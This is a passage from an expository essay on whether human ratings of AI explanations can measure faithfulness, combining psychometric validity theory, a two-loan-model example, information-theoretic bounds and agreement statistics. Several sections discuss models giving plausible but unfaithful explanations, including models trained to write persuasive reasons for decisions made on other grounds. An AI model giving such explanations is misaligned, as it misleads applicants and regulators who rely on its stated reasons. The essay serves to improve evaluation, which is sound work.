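# Construct validity of human ratings of explanation faithfulness in AI evaluation

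## What raters see when they judge an explanation

Many AI systems now give reasons for their outputs, and researchers often ask people to rate these explanations. One quality they ask about is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the computation inside the model that produced the output. Faithfulness is what psychologists call a construct, a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Faithfulness ratings have construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support interpreting them as a measure of faithfulness.

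Suppose two loan models, A and B, refuse the same applicant, who has a low income and lives in a postcode where many earlier borrowers defaulted. Both models give the explanation "income too low". Model A used the income figure, but model B ignored it and used the postcode, so the explanation is faithful only for model A. A rater who sees only the application, the refusal and the explanation has the same material in both cases, and so has no basis for scoring them differently. Adding raters does not help, because a hundred of them could all give the explanation top marks for both models and still be wrong about model B.

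### A typical rating study

Explanations of language models come in several forms, most of which Sun (2026) surveys in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*:

- Highlights mark the parts of the input that counted most towards the output, such as the income line on the loan form.
- Natural-language explanations give a reason in free text, such as "income too low".
- A chain of thought, or reasoning text, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.
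- Labels for internal features put into words what some piece of the network's activity represents.

The studies follow much the same procedure whatever form the explanation takes. Researchers sample outputs and ask two or more people to score the explanation shown with each one, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The raters work independently and often do not know which model produced the item. The researchers then report an average score and a measure of agreement, usually a version of kappa (κ), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Agreement is one form of reliability, the consistency of scores across raters, occasions or items.

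*SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning in models that handle both images and text, lists what its raters saw. Six annotators used a written rubric to score reasoning texts, with two annotators per item and 396 annotations in total. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the reasoning text, but nothing from inside the model. The researchers hid the model's identity and the scores given by an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater.

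Agreement between two annotators on "reasoning faithfulness" was 0.443. The paper attributes this to faithfulness being an "intrinsically subjective judgment", so that human agreement sets the upper limit for any rater. That seems wrong if faithfulness means truth to the mechanism, because whether model B used the postcode is a fact about model B, however much people's guesses differ. More likely, the annotators lacked the evidence and fell back on their own ideas of good reasoning. The paper's account of where the judge and the annotators diverged fits this. The judge had the spatial relations annotated for each item and marked down reasoning that reached the right answer without using them. The annotators had only the image and found the same reasoning acceptable.

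Studies differ more in how they word the question than in what they show raters. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) asked participants how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that an explanation was sensible and clear and "effectively captures the rationale". Any reader can judge whether an explanation is sensible and clear, but whether it captures the rationale depends on the model, and a score of 5 on this single item could reflect either. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to score the "authenticity" of 240 reasoning texts from 0 (entirely implausible) to 5 (highly realistic). They defined authenticity clearly enough, as clinical plausibility and realism, but a reader who sees only the word could easily take it to mean something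 closer to faithfulness.

Other medical studies follow the same pattern:

- In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (2026), experts saw a question, the correct answer, and two models' answers with short self-explanations. They rated the logical coherence of each explanation from 1 to 5.
- In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* (2026), two eye specialists rated the "traceability of reasoning" in 20 AI-written reports. The mean was 4.7 out of 5, and κ across the ratings was 0.92.
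- In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* (2026), three experts reviewed the ten risk factors that a model had ranked highest for each patient. A factor passed if at least two of them found it clinically plausible.

Under that last procedure, raters would accept "income" as an explanation for both loan models, because income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. An obstetrician would likewise accept blood glucose as a risk factor whether or not the network had relied on it.

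*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports separately collected user opinions and causal evidence on a model that answers questions about scanned documents and shows which regions it relied on. Seventeen participants worked through 204 examples, then completed a questionnaire on perceived faithfulness, trust and usability. They rated their agreement that the marked answer region helped them verify the answer at 6 out of 7. In a separate test, the researchers blanked out the parts of the model's relevance map that matched an independent estimate of what mattered for the question. Accuracy fell from 0.335 to 0.281, and to 0.175 when they also removed the model's internal representation of those regions. Removing everything outside the matching regions did not reduce accuracy. The masking test was an intervention, a deliberate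 change made to see whether the output changes, so its result depends on how the model works, whereas the questionnaire result depends on what participants thought of the display.

### Plausibility and the rule against human judgement

Those 17 people could assess only plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce what people would write, so its output is convincing, but nothing in the training ties that output to the model whose decisions it describes.

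*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems in which one component describes a model's internal state in words and a second component rebuilds the state from that description. A description of the model deciding to soften bad news is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The two components could also develop a code that carries the state accurately but that no person can read. A rater would reject this code and accept the description about bad news, even if the description were unfaithful.

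Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If it does not, the error has legal consequences, and people are less likely to catch it when the explanation is more convincing. Loan model B's explanation misleads people in the same way, though the stakes are lower. An applicant who reads "income too low" may find a better-paid job, apply again and get a second refusal, and a regulator looking for discrimination by postcode would find no mention of postcodes in the explanation.

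Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that researchers should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality to evaluate its faithfulness, because those judgements measure plausibility. They argue that people "cannot judge if an interpretation is faithful or not", because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, people cannot supply correct faithfulness labels for training or testing.

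A companion guideline from Jacovi and Goldberg rules out using human-provided correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because these answers reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. An explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. By that standard, seeing the correct answer further encouraged the *SpatialChain* annotators to judge plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance on a task as a test of faithfulness.

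The rule against human judgement holds for raters who see only the input, the output and the explanation, as in the studies above. They do not know the mechanism, so they cannot check whether the explanation describes it. The argument for the rule adds that people who do know the mechanism have no need for the explanation, but they can still judge it. An engineer who built model B to use the postcode, for example, can say at once that "income too low" is false. The argument therefore leaves open how well people could judge explanations if they had better evidence.

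Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree rather than judged yes or no. Every explanation simplifies, so they expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable. A rating scale at least allows for degrees.

Researchers still distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) restates the position that researchers can evaluate faithfulness, unlike plausibility, without human judgement. Sun adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model. Yet researchers continue to ask readers to judge faithfulness, and *FaithCoT-Bench*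 (2025) instructs an LLM judge to decide from the text whether a chain of thought reflects the model's internal computation.

### Three properties that share a name

Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an older use in text generation, where an output is faithful if the input supports it, from the question of whether an explanation reflects the reasoning behind a prediction. In work on chains of thought, "faithful" can also mean that the reasoning text matches the final answer.

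| Property | Question about the refusal | Model A | Model B | What a rater needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support by a source | Does the application show a low income? | Yes | Yes | The application and the explanation |
| Consistency of reasoning and answer | Does "income too low" point to a refusal? | Yes | Yes | The explanation and the decision |
| Truth to the mechanism | Did the income figure produce the refusal? | Yes | No | Evidence of what the model computed |

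Raters can check whether a source supports an answer, and they do so very consistently. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested systems that fetch documents and answer questions from them. Two experts independently scored 50 items, each made up of a question, an answer and the retrieved text. A score of 1 meant that the text supported every factual claim in the answer, a score of 0 meant that it supported none, and the experts were told to use no outside knowledge. Their scores correlated at 0.96, and κ was 0.93 when Levy and colleagues split the scale at 0.5. This agreement is roughly what one would expect, since the experts could look for each claim in the retrieved text.

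Raters may not apply the definition of faithfulness even when they have good evidence. In summarisation, a summary is usually defined as unfaithful if the source does not support every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's overall labels with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five LLM judges on four benchmarks. The human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they followed the strict rule for all five judges on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. The researchers could show that some of these labels were mistakes because they still had the source documents. In one benchmark, a reviewer checked 27 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 24 lacked support. Rereading the loan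 application, however, would not expose the mistake about model B.

Raters can see just as directly whether a response's reasoning matches its answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected 600 responses from two models on two datasets. In two-thirds of the cases, they had tried to mislead the model by starting its reasoning with a misleading statement. Three of eight raters judged each response. All three agreed on 554 of the 600, and κ was 0.879. The task is easy because raters can spot a mismatch by reading the response, without the picture or any knowledge of the model. In one of the paper's examples, a model reasons that a picture contains one curtain, then picks the option for two.

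Agreement also depends on how plainly the text shows the property being rated. Annotators for *RFEval* (2026), another benchmark of reasoning texts, reached κ = 0.921 when coding which position a text supported, but only 0.700 when identifying flaws.

### Why the agreement does not carry over

Zhao and colleagues state that by "faithfulness" they mean consistency between reasoning and answer. They say this is weaker than an accurate account of the model's internal decision-making, which is difficult to test at scale. A later reader who finds only "human agreement on faithfulness, 0.88" will not see that qualification.

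*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the gap exact. Let e₁ be a problem, e₂ the reasoning step a model writes, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) the answer it then gives. Write f₁ for the correct rule from problem to step, f₂ for the correct rule from step to answer, and f for the correct rule straight from problem to answer. A model that reasons stepwise gets its answer from the written step:

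f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂).

A model that skips the step gets its answer from the problem and ignores what it wrote:

f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁).

Suppose both models write the correct step, so that e₂ = f₁(e₁). The stepwise model answers f₂(f₁(e₁)), which equals f(e₁), the answer the other model computes directly from e₁. A reader sees the same problem, step and answer from both. The reasoning text is consistent in both cases, but it helped produce the answer only in the stepwise model.

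Changing e₂ while keeping e₁ fixed distinguishes the two models, because only the stepwise model's answer changes. The equivalent test for the loan models is to raise the applicant's income on the form and run both again. If the higher income clears model A's threshold, model A approves the loan, but model B still refuses it. A rater who reads the original printout cannot see that result.

A source can also support an answer without having influenced it. For example, a model can answer a question from what it memorised in training while the retrieved passage happens to contain the same fact. The two experts in the retrieval study would rightly score such an answer 1.

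Under the definitions in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, a model that is faithful when tested by intervention must also write consistent reasoning, so an inconsistent text, like the one about the curtain, counts against faithfulness. A consistent text has only avoided one way of failing. A response can even avoid it by containing no reasoning text, because the instructions that Zhao and colleagues wrote for their LLM judge count such a response as consistent.

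## What it takes for a rating to measure faithfulness

Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists had to work out when a test score counts as a measure of such a property. Their answers differ in ways that matter for faithfulness ratings, but all of them require a rating to be connected in some way to the mechanism that produced the model's output. Information theory limits how strong that connection can be when raters see only the input, the output and the explanation.

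### A construct and its expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where researchers have no fully adequate criterion, meaning an independent measure of the construct to check scores against. An employer can compare scores on a block-handling test with later job performance, but no single behaviour serves as such a criterion for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl therefore proposed defining a construct by the relations it should have with observable events and with other constructs. They called the full set of relations a nomological network and required some of them to involve things people can observe.

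Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. These interpretations imply different results when the threat is to the student's money instead, and they differ on whether the test should correlate with social class or career aims. Researchers can use such results to estimate the test's degree of validity, which Cronbach and Meehl wanted them to report instead of declaring that a test "is valid".

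For the explanation "income too low", a network might include these expectations:

- Raising the applicant's income above the threshold reverses the refusal.
- Moving the applicant to another postcode does not.
- People who have read the explanation predict the model's other decisions better than people who have not.
- Rewording the explanation without changing its content leaves it as faithful as before.

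None of these defines faithfulness, and each can fail for its own reasons. For example, a model might use income first and use the postcode only when the income is high. Together, though, they imply that faithfulness ratings should be high for model A, low for model B, and unchanged when only the wording changes. The usual average score and κ do not show whether ratings meet any of these requirements.

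Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that expert ratings should serve as the criterion. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening the blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than the test the rating was supposed to check. They remark that nobody really means "social stimulus value to psychiatrists" by "compulsive rigidity". Similarly, nobody uses "faithfulness" to mean an explanation's effect on its readers.

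The people who use a construct must also accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can count against the test for the first. The same happens when a paper uses "faithful" for reasoning that matches the answer and a reader takes it to mean reasoning that matches the mechanism behind the answer. Even if the paper validates its ratings well, it has validated them for a different construct from the one the reader has in mind.

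### What people conclude from a score

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test, a point he credited to Cronbach (1971). For Messick, validity is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take based on it. An average rating of 4.7 out of 5 might justify choosing one report format over another because doctors find it easier to follow, but it would not justify telling a regulator that the reports describe how the model reached its findings. Messick applied these principles to ratings as well as tests, and to scores given to objects as well as people, so they cover ratings of explanations.

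Messick named two threats to construct validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. Ratings based on the loan printout alone don't measure whether the income figure produced the refusal, which is the main part of faithfulness.

The second threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which Messick describes as "excess reliable variance" that comes from other constructs or from the method of measurement. Adding raters reduces random error but not a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for confident prose. Because that bias recurs in every replication, researchers can mistake it for a real difference in faithfulness.

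Cronbach and Meehl showed how to roughly estimate such contamination. The squared correlation between a test and something irrelevant to the construct is the minimum share of the test's reliable variance that is irrelevant. Suppose faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.8 with ratings of writing quality, and writing quality had nothing to do with faithfulness. At least 64% of the reliable variance in the faithfulness ratings would then be irrelevant to faithfulness.

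Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick wrote that extraneous clues can make a test too easy for some people, and that irrelevant demands, such as advanced reading in a history test, can make it too hard. Similarly, raters readily accept a familiar reason, such as low income, whichever model gives it, but can underrate a reason that is true but strange. If a third loan model refused people who apply late at night and explained a refusal with "applied after 11 p.m.," raters might well mark the explanation down as absurd, although it would be exactly right.

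Whether a factor is irrelevant to a rating depends on the construct being measured. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct "mathematical power". Likewise, clarity is relevant to a rating of how useful an explanation is but contaminates a rating of how faithful it is. The single questionnaire item in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* mixes usefulness and faithfulness.

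Messick also considered the consequences of using a score, but counted harm against validity only when it came from measurement error. In the loan case, the ratings are less valid if a regulator clears model B because raters liked its explanations, and people in the affected postcodes suffer as a result. The lender's loss of business after an accurate measure exposes model B would not count against that measure's validity.

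### A causal requirement

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this requirement because heat expands mercury. The paper argues that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

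The first condition is easy to meet for the loan models, since there is a fact about which figure each one used. It is harder to meet for a large neural network because people can describe the network's computation at several levels, from single neurons to broad strategies, and an explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. Until researchers say which level they mean, "faithfulness" may not name a single attribute.

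The second condition is harder to meet. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a mechanism, so an experimenter can vary it by changing either one. Suppose the experimenter keeps the explanation "income too low" and swaps model A for model B. The explanation goes from faithful to unfaithful, but the printout stays the same, so raters have no basis for changing their ratings.

Now suppose the experimenter keeps the model the same and changes the explanation to "too many defaults in this postcode". Ratings would probably change, perhaps falling from 5 to 2 because the new reason seems unfair. That fall is correct for model A, but the same fall is wrong for model B, because the new explanation is true of model B. Raters are responding to the wording in both cases, and their ratings happen to match faithfulness only for model A. A study that used only model A would report that ratings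 track faithfulness.

The three accounts lead to different conclusions when ratings correlate with faithfulness without faithfulness affecting the ratings. Suppose careful developers build models whose explanations are both more faithful and better written, and raters reward good writing. Ratings would then correlate with faithfulness across models. Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, this correlation gives the ratings some support until another prediction fails, such as the one about rewording. Under Messick's, good writing is a rival interpretation to rule out, although the ratings might still have some use in choosing a developer. Under Borsboom and colleagues' account, the ratings do not measure faithfulness, however high the correlation, because differences in faithfulness do not cause the differences in scores.

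The causal requirement seems right because a correlation between ratings and faithfulness that depends on good writing lasts only until a developer trains a model to write well without making its explanations more faithful. Developers have good reason to train models to write well.

In practice, the accounts of validity are closer than their definitions suggest. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind test responses was possibly the most illuminating evidence. Cronbach and Meehl considered retesting after an experimental intervention more powerful than retesting after ordinary experience. They cite a finding that patients did worse on a maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Its author took this as evidence that the maze test was the better measure of planning. The equivalent for faithfulness ratings is to alter the model and check whether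 the ratings change.

Researchers still disagree about how to define validity. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues keep the causal requirement and criticise current guidelines for making validity depend partly on interpretations that do not concern measurement.

### How much a rating can reveal

In the loan example, raters can learn nothing about the mechanism from the printout. For the general case, we can use mutual information to measure how much a printout reveals. Mutual information, written I(P; Q), is the average amount by which knowing P reduces uncertainty about Q. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and it is zero when P and Q are independent.

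Let x be the input, y the output, E the explanation, M the mechanism and R the rating. Let V = (x, y, E) be everything on the printout.

1. The rating depends on the printout and on the rater. Let U stand for whatever the rater brings, such as standards, mood and general beliefs about lending. Then R = g(V, U) for some function g.

2. Assume that the rater has no inside knowledge of the case. Once V is fixed, U then has no further connection with M.

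3. It follows that R is independent of M given V, which in symbols is I(R; M | V) = 0.

4. The information that R and V jointly carry about M can be split up in two ways, and both must give the same total:

I(V; M) + I(R; M | V) = I(R; M) + I(V; M | R).

5. The second term on the left is zero by step 3, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

I(R; M) ≤ I(V; M) = I(x, y, E; M).

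By the data processing inequality, a rating cannot carry more information about the mechanism than the printout does. Because V and M together determine the explanation's faithfulness, F, the same steps show that I(R; F) ≤ I(V; F). The limit also applies to a panel of raters, provided that none of them has inside knowledge, since all of their scores depend on the same printout.

Cronbach and Meehl cite an earlier case in which mathematical analysis alone undermined a measure that relied on judges. Researchers had measured "empathy" by asking judges to predict how someone they had briefly observed would fill in a questionnaire. The analysis showed that the scores depended on how a judge tended to see people in general, so they could not be evidence of skill at reading a particular person.

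In the loan example, suppose a refusal is equally likely to come from model A or model B, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the mechanism. Both models produce the same printout, so I(V; M) = 0 and the ratings carry no information about it. Even the best possible rater is right only half the time about whether the explanation is faithful.

If nine in ten explanations were faithful, a rater who always answered "faithful" would be right 90% of the time. Those ratings would give no information about which explanations were unfaithful, because every explanation would get the same rating. High accuracy on a set of mostly faithful explanations is therefore weak evidence that raters can detect the unfaithful ones.

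### When the printout gives something away

The limit is zero only when the printout reveals nothing. Suppose researchers collect equal numbers of refusals from the two models. All the refused applicants live in postcodes with many defaults, and every refusal comes with the explanation "income too low". Model A refuses only people with low incomes, while Model B refuses everybody in these postcodes, one in five of whom has a high income.

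A rater who reads "income too low" beside a high income has good reason to object. These cases make up 10% of the whole set, and all of them come from model B. In the other 90%, the printouts look alike and model A is only slightly more likely, at five chances in nine. The printouts then carry

I(V; M) = 1 − 0.9 × h(4/9) ≈ 0.11 bits,

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The best possible rater would now be right 60% of the time, up from 50%.

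Ratings made without access to the mechanism can therefore have some validity if unfaithful explanations leave visible traces. How often they leave such traces does not follow from the inequality. It has to be measured, and it may well differ between kinds of model, task and explanation. The inequality also does not show that people are bad judges.

Even where traces exist, this does not show that the ratings are good measures of faithfulness. The 60% figure assumes a rater who notices every mismatch and knows what it implies, but real raters may skim the form. Mutual information also doesn't indicate whether higher ratings go with more faithful explanations. If raters preferred model B's less faithful explanations to model A's because they were longer and more polished, the ratings would carry information about the mechanism but rank the two models in the wrong order.

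Traces can also disappear. If model B's developer rewarded the model for explanations that raters accept, it might learn to write "debts too high" for high earners with large debts. Its decisions would still depend on the postcode, but the printouts would contain less evidence of this.

If raters also see other evidence Z, the bound rises to I(V, Z; M). Suppose Z is the result of rerunning the low-income application with a higher income, which tells the two models apart. Z then supplies the whole missing bit, and the same rater who could only guess before can now be right every time.

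### How AI evaluation took up validity theory

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) gave computer scientists an early statement of this problem in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argued that many unfair systems arise because developers confuse a construct with the thing they measure in its place. In one of their examples, American health programmes used models to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the models predicted the cost of care instead. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the models failed to identify many Black patients who needed care.

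Jacobs and Wallach divided construct validity into seven aspects, including convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct. They warned that agreement with measures nobody has properly validated gives "a false sense of security". A score for the risk of reoffending that relies on arrest records will probably agree with other scores that do too, even though arrests are a poor record of crimes. An LLM judge and a human rater who read the same loan printout can similarly agree because they share the same evidence, even if that evidence is a poor guide to whether the explanation is faithful.

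They left agreement between raters out of their framework because they considered it less immediately relevant to quantitative methods, and focused on whether a measure gives the same result at different times. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which uses the framework to examine LLM judges, also defines reliability as stability over time. A judge that gives the explanation "income too low" the same score every week passes that test, whichever of the two loan models the explanation is for.

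*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied Messick's theory to metrics for scoring generated text. It separates cases where a validated criterion is available from cases where researchers have to build an argument without one. Researchers usually lack such a criterion for faithfulness ratings of a large commercial model, but they could have one for ratings of a model built to use the postcode.

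Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. They divide the work into four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition that ties it to observable events, the instruments, and the measurements. In their view, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Their example is two stereotyping benchmarks whose crowdworkers had only a loose definition and had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is.

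Many faithfulness ratings use a five-point scale without defining faithfulness. It would be better to define it as something like "the explanation names the input whose change would reverse the decision". Raters would then all be answering the same question, but they still could not answer it from the same printout. They would also need evidence of whether changing that input reverses the decision.

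In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim someone wants to make. The further the claim goes beyond what the researchers measured, the more evidence it needs. High scores on olympiad mathematics problems are reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow the view, endorsed by several professional organisations, that validity depends on interpretation, and note that Borsboom and colleagues disagree. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* presents the approach to policymakers, beginning with what exactly someone is claiming.

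Under their approach, ordinary rating studies can still support some claims. "Readers found these explanations convincing" is close to what the raters reported, so it needs little more than a decent sample. "These explanations describe how the model decides" goes far beyond what they reported, and supporting it requires evidence other than more ratings of the same kind.

It is less clear how far practice has changed. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About 13% of the benchmarks used human ratings for at least part of the scoring, and 17% used LLM judges.

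Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models similarly, as they should if their names describe what they measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and adapted the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares measures of several constructs across several methods. Safety benchmarks that shared a concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same score format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, which supposedly measures social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A scale labelled "faithfulness" could be mislabelled in the same way.

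Researchers have also begun to validate the scoring instruments. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a structured survey that a language model fills in about other language models. For each of nine cognitive dimensions, the assessor gives six component judgements, excerpts as evidence, its reasoning and a confidence score. This detail makes a score easier to trace. But if a survey like this were used to judge faithfulness from the printout alone, all six judgements would still be limited by I(x, y, E; M).

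## Why raters agree without seeing the mechanism

People who rate explanations from the printout alone often agree closely, even though the printout may carry little or no information about the mechanism. Researchers usually report this agreement as a sign that the ratings are good. It shows that something in the items led different people to similar scores, but raters who ignore faithfulness can produce the same agreement coefficient as raters who respond to it.

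### What agreement coefficients compute

The formula for Cohen's κ is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the proportion of items to which both raters gave the same label. The chance figure, pₑ, is the proportion one would expect if each rater used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two raters label 100 explanations of loan refusals:

| | Rater 2: faithful | Rater 2: unfaithful | Total |
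|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: faithful | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Rater 1: unfaithful | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 items, so pₒ = 0.90. Each of them accepts 75% of the explanations, so by chance they would both say "faithful" 0.75² = 56.25% of the time and both say "unfaithful" 0.25² = 6.25% of the time. That makes pₑ = 0.625 and κ = 0.275 / 0.375 = 0.73, which researchers commonly describe as substantial agreement.

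κ would be 0.73 whether the 70 explanations that both raters accepted were all true of the models or all false.

Krippendorff's α works on the same principle but allows any number of raters, missing scores and numerical scales:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole set. On a five-point scale, researchers can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. Only some versions count a rater's general leniency as disagreement. These coefficients compare ratings with other ratings.

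### How reliability limits validity

Agreement still matters, because very inconsistent ratings cannot measure anything well. In classical test theory, a score X is the sum of a stable part T and random error. T is the average an item would get over endless repeated ratings, and reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the error is unrelated to faithfulness, F, then

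corr(X, F) = √ρ × corr(T, F) ≤ √ρ.

The correlation between ratings and faithfulness can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, so the maximum is 0.89 when reliability is 0.80 and 0.50 when it is 0.25. High reliability doesn't guarantee any correlation, since the stable part of the score may be unrelated to faithfulness. For example, weighing a loan application repeatedly would give nearly the same number each time without showing why the model refused it.

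### Equal agreement, unequal validity

A simple model shows how little agreement reveals about what raters are responding to. Suppose each rating is

R = aF + bP + error,

where P is plausibility, and a and b are the weights that raters give to faithfulness and plausibility. Let F and P each have a variance of 1 and a correlation r of 0.2, so that faithful explanations tend to be slightly more convincing. Each rater's error has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to everything else. The part of the rating that all raters share then has variance

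S = a² + b² + 2abr,

which gives

- reliability of one rater = S / (S + 0.25)
- correlation of one rater with faithfulness = (a + br) / √(S + 0.25).

If raters respond only to plausibility (a = 0, b = 1), their shared variance is 1, so their reliability is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. Their ratings correlate with faithfulness at 0.2 / √1.25 = 0.18, and only because F and P are slightly correlated.

Another group of raters also gives some weight to faithfulness, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9. Their shared variance is 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.108 = 1.008. Their reliability is again 0.80, but their ratings' correlation with faithfulness is 0.48 / √1.258 = 0.43.

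| | Plausibility only | Plausibility and some faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of a three-rater average | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of one rater with faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of a three-rater average with faithfulness | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Limit as the number of raters grows | 0.20 | 0.48 |

A researcher who has only the ratings cannot tell which column describes the ratings. Adding raters improves the reported reliability in both cases, but it raises the first group's correlation only from 0.18 towards 0.20. Raters who see only the printout can belong to the second group only if the printout contains some information about the mechanism.

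The first group's correlation also depends entirely on r. If a developer trained a model to write persuasive explanations for decisions it made on other grounds, r might fall to −0.2. The correlation between ratings and faithfulness would then be −0.18, so less faithful explanations would tend to get higher ratings, but reliability would still be 0.80.

### Separating the sources of variance

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed in the decades after his paper with Meehl, splits the variance in ratings by its source. In the simplest design, every rater scores every item. The variance then has one part for differences between items, one for differences in raters' leniency, and a remainder that covers random error and raters' individual reactions to particular items. When n raters' scores are averaged, the reliability with which they rank the items is

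Var(items) / (Var(items) + Var(remainder) / n).

Adding raters shrinks only the remainder. Faithfulness and plausibility both contribute to Var(items), so this design cannot separate them. In the second group above, the item variance is 1.008. Plausibility alone contributes 0.81, faithfulness alone contributes 0.09, and the overlap between them contributes the remaining 0.108.

A researcher can separate them by treating the wording and the model as distinct sources of variance and pairing every wording with every model. Suppose each loan model comes with each of two explanations, and all raters give identical scores. The table shows three patterns they might produce:

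| Explanation | Model | Wording only | Faithfulness only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Income too low" | A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "Income too low" | B | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| "Too many defaults in this postcode" | A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Too many defaults in this postcode" | B | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Raters agree perfectly in all three patterns. In the first, all the variance (2.25) comes from the wording. In the second, neither the wording nor the model has any effect on average. All the variance comes from their interaction, meaning the score for a wording depends on which model it describes. In the third, the wording accounts for 1.00 and the interaction for 0.25, so a fifth of the variance reflects faithfulness.

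Faithfulness depends on both the wording of an explanation and the model that produced it, so it belongs in the interaction between the two. An ordinary rating study cannot estimate that interaction because each decision comes with only one explanation, from the model that made the decision. Even the paired design works only if raters can tell the two models apart.

### When low agreement misleads

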